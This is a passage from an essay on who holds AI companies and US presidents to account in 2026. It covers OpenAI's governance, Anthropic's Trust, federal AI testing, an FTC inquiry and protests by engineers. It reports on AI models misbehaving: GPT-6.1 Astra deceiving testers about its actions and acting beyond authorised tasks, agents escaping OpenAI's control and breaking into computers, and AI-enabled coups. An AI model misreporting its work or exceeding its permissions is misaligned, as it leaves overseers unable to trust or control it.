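Musk's defeat in Texas also shows the limits of political spending. He spent roughly $224 million there, far more than any AI company's political budget. Several winners now talk about using their power against the industry. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas Congress would print.

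### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk had influence in Ukraine without needing to persuade a politician, because the army depended on Starlink, an internet service that his company SpaceX runs through thousands of satellites. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for Starlink in a public post, and SpaceX switched it on within hours. Ukrainian forces were soon using it to communicate and to guide drones.

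The best-known story about Musk's power in Ukraine was first reported incorrectly. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that in September 2022 Musk secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea, which Russia occupied. Ukrainian naval drones approaching the Russian fleet supposedly lost their connection and washed ashore. An extract in the Washington Post spread the story around the world.

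Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea and, when they found it did not, asked Musk to extend it for the attack. Musk refused because he feared a much wider war. The Washington Post also corrected its extract.

Refusing to extend a service is a weaker use of power than cutting it off during an attack. Even so, Musk, a businessman, decided whether a US ally could carry out a naval operation. The corrected version of events rests largely on his own account of what he had decided and when.

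President Zelensky would plainly have decided differently from Musk, but it is less clear that Musk overrode the American president. Musk later said that US sanctions prevented him from providing Starlink service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if President Biden had ordered him to. Biden was also trying to avoid a direct war with Russia, so he might have refused the Ukrainians' request himself.

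In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. In late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing, Musk reportedly ordered an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals went offline, and soldiers lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, Musk shut off a working service in Kherson, roughly as Isaacson had wrongly described him doing in Crimea.

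Musk's power came from Ukraine's lack of a comparable network to switch to and SpaceX's continuing control over where the terminals worked, not from lobbying. The US government later gained more say by paying for Starlink service in Ukraine, under a contract with SpaceX that the Pentagon announced in June 2023.

Anthropic had no equivalent power over the Pentagon in 2026, because it could not switch off the Claude models the military already had. But an army that relied on a model running on the developer's servers would be in much the same position as the Ukrainians. If the developer cut the connection during a battle, a contract might not help the army quickly enough.

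## Whom do executives and presidents answer to?

If an executive cut off a service that an army was using in battle, the army could do little at the time, but another body might make him explain himself afterwards. Under Bovens's definition, he is accountable only if that body can also judge his explanation and impose consequences. It also matters whether the body can act quickly, because developers replace their models every few months, and whether its powers have ever been used, because untested powers may not work. Chief executives and presidents both answer to several bodies, but each of those bodies is weak in at least one of these respects.

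### Altman's dismissal and return

A chief executive answers most directly to the board, and OpenAI's board showed in 2023 how fast a board can act. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its investors had no vote on who ran it. Its six directors were Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

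Investors began pressing for Altman's return almost at once. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

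The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But OpenAI's value lay in its staff and in computers that Microsoft paid for, and it could have lost both within weeks. The directors made their position worse by refusing to give details, so employees could not assess the accusation against a chief executive they knew. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

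The directors, too, had lacked information. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left directors no chance to question the release beforehand.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Two state attorneys general have since had more lasting success than the directors. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI had to satisfy Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it is based, before it could reorganise. In December 2024 it proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

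In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

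Under the conditions Jennings and Bonta set, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

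OpenAI's overseers formally have more power than they did in 2023. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be reviewing decisions they had helped to make. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee considered halting Astra. Staff and investors, whose opposition brought Altman back, could also resist an order to halt a release. They have more to lose now, since OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the spring of 2026, about ten times its 2023 value.

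### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk asked a court to remove Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI, paid for much of its early work, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He also wanted the court to reverse the 2025 restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. SFist puts the damages he sought at $79 billion to $134 billion.

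On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to bring the claim about the charity and two for the claim about enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal and wrote that the only question was "WHEN they did it". That goes too far, because the jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong.

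Musk would probably have struggled to undo the restructuring even if he had sued in time. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers was deeply hesitant to reverse the work of public officials. This makes the attorneys general more important, since a court may treat their agreement with a company as final. The public therefore depends on how well they negotiated.

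The trial did bring out information that OpenAI had kept private. Altman had to answer questions under oath about his honesty, and the court heard that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had said he told different people opposite things. Brockman's work journals became public. But it took a lawsuit by a billionaire with a rival company to bring this out, and he sued for his own reasons. OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

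### Anthropic's Trust and the stock market

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a group of outsiders. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before listing its shares, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

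The Trust's majority is four of seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share. Any four founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders. Together the founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company.

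NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade the directors it had elected to remove him, or replace them with people who would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, they have the legal power to do roughly what OpenAI's chief executive and staff did in 2023, when they defeated the board.

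The case for such an override is that without one, a few mistaken trustees could do great damage and nobody could correct them. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would choose their own successors. But the people the Trust oversees hold the override, and a public official or a court would be a more independent check on bad trustees.

The stock listing gives outsiders more information but little more control. Anthropic now has to publish regular financial results, and its executives risk lawsuits and even prosecution if they mislead investors. The listing also lets more shareholders sue under Delaware law if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public benefit. In an unlisted company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares, which for Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at the offer price. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million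 are enough, so thousands more investors can now sue. They would still find it hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares cannot bring this kind of case.

Outsiders will not automatically gain control of Anthropic when its founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms, and only about a third will come up for election each year. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, both from outside the company: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

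Investors can put pressure on executives even when they cannot outvote them. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes would give him welcome protection from investors who wanted a dangerous model released early, but they would protect him just as well from investors who wanted him to be more careful.

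At Meta and SpaceX, one person at each company has the power that Anthropic's founders share. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power with Musk when it listed in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise policy issues such as children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Zuckerberg still runs the company, whose shareholders bear that cost.

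### Courts, Congress and the midterms

The courts have been the quickest to act against presidents, who have no board that can dismiss them overnight. Judge Lin suspended Trump's ban on Anthropic four weeks after he announced it, and the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills in less than two months. But judges can act only after somebody sues, and they usually undo the order without punishing the president who gave it. The Supreme Court has protected presidents from claims for damages over their official acts since 1982, and in 2024 it gave them broad immunity from prosecution for such acts. Chief executives have no such protection. Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the blood-testing company Theranos, went to prison in 2023 for defrauding investors.

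Congress can remove a president, but the Senate has never convicted one. Congress relies much more on hearings, subpoenas, budgets and votes on nominees, and a determined administration can delay most of these. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019, but he did not testify until 2021, after Trump had left office. A majority must also want to use these powers. When Democrats questioned Kessler about the export order in July 2026, they were in the minority and could not subpoena the Commerce Department's records by themselves.

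Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House by an Associated Press estimate. From January they will have the power to demand the evaluation on which Kessler said the order was based. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) notes that they will also be able to challenge Trump's nominees and block parts of his legislative programme. Passing AI laws that he opposes will be much harder, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and as many as 13 in the Senate.

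Voters punished Trump's party in the midterms rather than Trump, who cannot run again. It is also unclear how much his AI policy affected their votes. The Indian Express lists the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country as their main concerns, although anger over data centres mattered in some races. The export order ended four months before the vote and six months before the new Congress meets. Even voters who cared mainly about AI could not have known much about the government's safety testing, because the administration had stopped publishing the results.

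### The independence of CAISSI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, used to publish some of its findings, such as a September 2025 comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop issuing public reports while the administration carried out the president's new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House had also made it withdraw an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued testing models without publishing the results.

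In April the White House had already asked a new director of the centre to resign, days after he arrived. He had once worked for Anthropic, and some officials thought he was asked to leave because of the feud with the company. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had recently asked staff at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Its article, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relies on two anonymous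 former officials.

The administration has a reasonable argument for the move. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, and some people think being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and money. More money would help, since the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It was also never legally independent, because a presidential appointee runs Commerce.

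But the move brings testers closer to the officials who decide whether to promote or restrict a model. A tester who reports to those officials may learn which result they want. An informal arrangement also makes it hard for Congress to find out later who asked for what. The centre's reports gave outsiders some protection against this, because university scientists could compare the published results with their own.

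Without those reports, the public cannot tell how dangerous the models are, how thorough the government's tests are, or whether officials treat rival companies alike. Outsiders could not check what federal officials had tested in Astra before its launch, or the evaluation that Kessler said was the basis for the order against Anthropic. Secrecy can therefore protect a company from an embarrassing result and let an administration issue an order without having to justify it.

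Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report on how a model attacks a power grid could help someone attack one. But officials could publish the scores, an outline of the method and the level at which they would restrict a model. They could show the rest to the congressional intelligence committees. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of "immense public consequence" should be explained publicly.

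### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Unlike CAISSI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to give it evidence. The commission began investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in the summer. A senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the commission subpoenaed both companies, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

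The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what their models did. Such a case would punish a company for misleading customers about a risk, but not necessarily for taking the risk, and it might lead companies to promise less.

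The Federal Trade Commission can impose serious penalties, though it usually takes years. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay it $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order, but Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive.

Whether the executives have to answer to the commission depends partly on the president. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, which left only Republicans. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. He could face pressure to be lenient with companies Trump needs, or to pursue one that has angered Trump. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The inquiry covers both OpenAI, which has mostly cooperated with the administration, and Anthropic, which has sued it.

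The president's accountability depends in turn on companies disclosing how the government treats them. The public learned largely from Anthropic's lawsuit how the Pentagon had treated the company, and Anthropic also disclosed the Commerce Department's private letter. If a member of the president's own task force is investigating a company, that company has a reason to keep quiet next time, and Congress and the courts may then never learn that there was anything to examine.

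State attorneys general can weaken this mutual dependence because the president cannot dismiss them. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on 14 October, according to Engadget, and Bonta filed his own case in November. Courts have not yet decided whether those laws apply to accidents in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers but no customer is deceived.

### What the public wants

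Polls suggest that Americans want the government to control AI but doubt that it can. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a recent survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent of the US adults polled said AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. CBS News does not give the sample size.

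That survey shows what people think the government should do, but not whether they trust it to do so. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults about trust. About six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew's survey predates Trump's second term and the conflicts of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

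The table compares the main bodies that chief executives and presidents answer to.

| Who answers | To whom | Speed | Information | Sanction | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The company's board | Hours or days | Mostly what executives and staff choose to tell it | Dismissal | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days |
| Chief executive | Shareholders | Usually once a year | Financial reports and other filings | Votes, lawsuits or selling their shares | Founders can outvote them at Anthropic and Meta |
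| Chief executive | The FTC and state attorneys general | Months or years | Documents and sworn testimony | Penalties, lawsuits and conditions on a restructuring | Two attorneys general set conditions for OpenAI in 2025 |
| President | Courts | Weeks or months, once somebody sues | Evidence that the parties file | Undoing an order | A judge suspended the ban on Anthropic in four weeks |
| President | Congress | Months or years | Hearings and subpoenas, if the majority wants them | Cutting budgets, rejecting nominees, impeachment and removal | The Senate has never removed a president |
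| President | Voters | Every two years for his party, every four for the presidency | Only what becomes public | Defeat | Trump's party lost both chambers in November 2026 |

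## Can engineers act as a check?

Boards, regulators and courts depend on people inside a company to tell them what is happening there. Engineers usually know first because they train the models and run the tests. The company also cannot continue without their work. Some think this position gives them a duty to stop dangerous uses as well as report them. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to highlight and prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO* (2026).

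### Where their leverage comes from

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can find another job quickly. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that this scarcity makes AI researchers and engineers political actors in their own right. Reis doubts that governments alone will restrain AI companies, since states competing for power want strong companies, and concludes that pressure must also come from the staff.

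Engineers who are hard to replace have the most leverage when they threaten to leave together. One researcher's resignation may set a company back some weeks, but when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the board gave in within days and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had fired. Staff used their leverage here to protect an executive, though they might also use it to restrain one.

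Engineers can also influence a decision by knowing what is wrong with a model. An executive may ignore a report that a model lies about its actions, but will find it harder to claim ignorance later. This only works if the engineers understand what they are seeing. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed the first signs of the Hugging Face break-in two months before they understood what the signs meant. If managers ignore a report, a single employee can disclose the problem to outsiders.

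Wealth can make it easier or harder for engineers to object. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many OpenAI and Anthropic employees as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires" (the latter are worth at least $10 million). Someone that rich can afford to resign on principle. But until employees fully own their shares and can sell them, resigning may mean giving up the fortune, and a public warning may reduce its value.

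### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff won the best-known victory in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Google's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Fortune (2026) writes that the protest also made Google wary of any project that would help the US defence industry.

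Google's staff changed what their employer did, but the Pentagon found other suppliers and Maven continued. Palantir built the software that grew out of Maven, and that software was running Claude when the military chose targets in Iran.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted only as long as its executives wanted it to, because the employees who had won it had no contract or law with which to enforce it. The company removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who co-signed the announcement, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments on national security.

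By then Google had also shown that employees could lose their jobs for protesting. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and more in the following days.

### Letters in the Pentagon dispute

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The tactic worked only if nobody knew where the others stood, so the signatories wanted to make their position public.

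That was a sensible response, but the signatories were not the people negotiating with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic.

In March, 37 Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to Gizmodo. One of them was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic later that month, though she had a great deal of evidence besides the brief.

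Google was meanwhile negotiating its own classified contract. In April, more than 600 staff, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to reject it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google would have no way to see how the military used its models. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarises the staff's complaint by saying that "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

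Google signed the contract with the Pentagon anyway. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it does not let Google "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so Google has little way to enforce those limits if the Pentagon interprets them loosely. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. In July he signed another open letter, still as a Google employee.

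Roughly one in 20 employees of Google's parent company signed in 2018, compared with about one in 300 in 2026, although most of the later signatories worked on AI. Google also had more to lose by 2026. According to The Next Web, it had won part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had supplied Gemini to three million of the department's personnel. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so they would probably have got the work if Google had refused. Google had also just seen the Pentagon punish a supplier that refused.

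### "Pacing the Frontier"

Company executives supported the largest letter of the year. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

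The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dean Ball, who had defended Anthropic in the spring and now worked for OpenAI. Almost a quarter (267) signed anonymously. A letter against their bosses would presumably attract fewer signatures, since so many people hid their names on one their bosses supported.

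Altman did not sign at launch, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in a statement to CNN that slowing down might become necessary, and that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers can check executives, because the two groups largely agreed on this subject. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

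The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP, which examined their claims. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found that much less was understood about how far this would speed up AI or what dangers it would bring. It still thought some government preparation was justified.

The government has done little of what the letter asked. Trump rejected a slowdown in September. His Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said afterwards that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).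 The channel might help after an accident, but the signatories wanted a way to slow development before one happened.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

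Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees' shares don't begin to vest until six. He told Axios that he had therefore gained nothing from promoting the company's value. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* also reports that he admitted he had never seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but feared that the race would eventually force it to. His resignation was thus an insider's warning, but it did not reveal a specific defect or broken rule that a regulator could investigate.

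*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply was arguably more damaging than the resignation, because his job is to work on the problem and he had much more to lose. Senator Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

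Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon resigned. But he had been asking for stronger government powers since June and had signed the July letter, so he might well have written the essay even if Coxon had not resigned. Coxon's clearest achievement was bringing a debate within the industry to a very large audience.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Engineers came closest to stopping a model's release at OpenAI. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Korea Times attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

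In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more often deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and it was worse at staying within the tasks users had authorised. It sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than the earlier model, but too ready to act without permission.

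OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, and press reports attribute it to "OpenAI" or "the company". Under the 2025 framework, Altman or his delegate would have had the authority to make it, but OpenAI was by then rewriting that framework. The researchers supplied the evidence and probably a recommendation. Nothing public suggests they could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

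He also had business reasons to agree with them. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI was already under investigation over agents that had escaped its control. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and was promising more soon. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra still meant giving up a launch well suited to the conference. But we can't tell from this decision what would happen if researchers objected to a model that customers loved and a competitor was about to match.

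### What whistleblower law protects

Employees whose managers overrule a safety concern can raise it outside the company, but they may lose their jobs or a lot of money. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to stop using exit agreements under which people who criticised it could lose their vested shares.

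California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has offered whistleblowers some protection since January 2026. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform directors every quarter.

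These protections are narrow. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover a pretraining researcher who happens to find a problem. The law does not mention contractors, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or posts on X. The threshold is also high. To be protected, an OpenAI engineer who had understood the strange network traffic in May would have had to believe that it pointed to a possible catastrophe, or that the company had violated SB 53. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected illegal conduct, but a company can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law.

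Federal law protects whistleblowers in particular situations. Employees of defence contractors are protected when they tell Congress, an inspector general or certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public safety connected with a Pentagon contract. Employees of listed companies are protected when they report securities fraud. The securities protection would cover an engineer who believed that a listed developer had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who thought the company had accurately described a terrible risk.

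The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger from AI to regulators or Congress, even if the company had broken no law. Employers could not make workers waive this protection, and a worker fired unlawfully could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

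Even that bill would not have covered most of the people in this section. Google's staff objected to a legal, public contract, and Coxon spoke out about a race that was already visible to everyone. Whistleblower law protects people who reveal secrets, so an engineer who disagrees with a company's openly stated policy has to persuade managers or leave.

### When Claude does the work

Engineers may also find it harder to threaten to leave as AI takes over their work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, Axios reports. In September Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

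Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude to programmers and was preparing to list its shares. It used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led, and people still supervised the research. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of its share of the labour, because it leaves out the time a programmer spends deciding what to build and checking the result.

Even if the figures are accurate, people still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research in August, so a mass walkout would probably stop work on its next model. The trend is more worrying for anyone who relies on staff as a check, because if Claude's share kept growing at close to that pace, a company might be able to lose half its engineers in a dispute and carry on. The few who remained essential could each have more leverage, but they would probably be senior people with large shareholdings,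 and executives could win over ten people more easily than a thousand.

Automation could also leave engineers knowing less about their own systems. Engineers learn where a system is fragile by writing it, and they may miss a fault if they only skim thousands of lines that a model wrote. The models could report problems themselves, and they sometimes refuse tasks, but the company that trains them can train away refusals it finds inconvenient.

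Engineers who want lasting powers therefore have a reason to seek them soon. The staff who won Google's pledge in 2018 were relying on the company still needing their goodwill. A right to take an objection to the board or a regulator would remain even if demand for programmers fell.

### Engineers without a mandate

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" applies equally to their employees, and Palmer Luckey made much the same complaint about the Maven protest. The 600 Google employees who wanted to keep Gemini off classified networks were also unelected. Nearly half of the first signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for one company, so they did not even represent the industry.

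An engineer who declines a task is not claiming any such authority. Google could assign someone else, and the Pentagon could hire another company, as it did after 2018. The objection becomes stronger when many engineers with scarce skills refuse together, because they may then settle a public question for everyone. Although they would be using an ordinary freedom that workers have, voters could not reverse the resulting policy.

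How much weight engineers' objections deserve depends on what they are objecting to. OpenAI's researchers had measured how often GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions, and being elected would not have given anyone better information about that. But knowing how to train Gemini does not make someone a better judge of whether the Pentagon should use it on classified networks. Google's staff could explain why the company would be unable to monitor its models on those networks, which gave them a good reason to demand a hearing, but not the final decision.

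It would be reasonable to let engineers briefly halt a release when they find a defect, provided they show their evidence. Someone with a public mandate, or at least the board, would then have to decide whether the release goes ahead. Engineers would need less of a mandate for a temporary halt than for a permanent veto, just as a factory worker may stop a production line without deciding what the factory makes.

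In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon called the race to superintelligence an arrogant gamble that nobody should start from a private company's Slack, its internal chat service. He did not claim that researchers should decide either.

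## Whose control makes a seizure of power more likely?

Once AI can do most of a company's research, its executives have less reason to listen to engineers who object. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to soldiers and officials in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research institute Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

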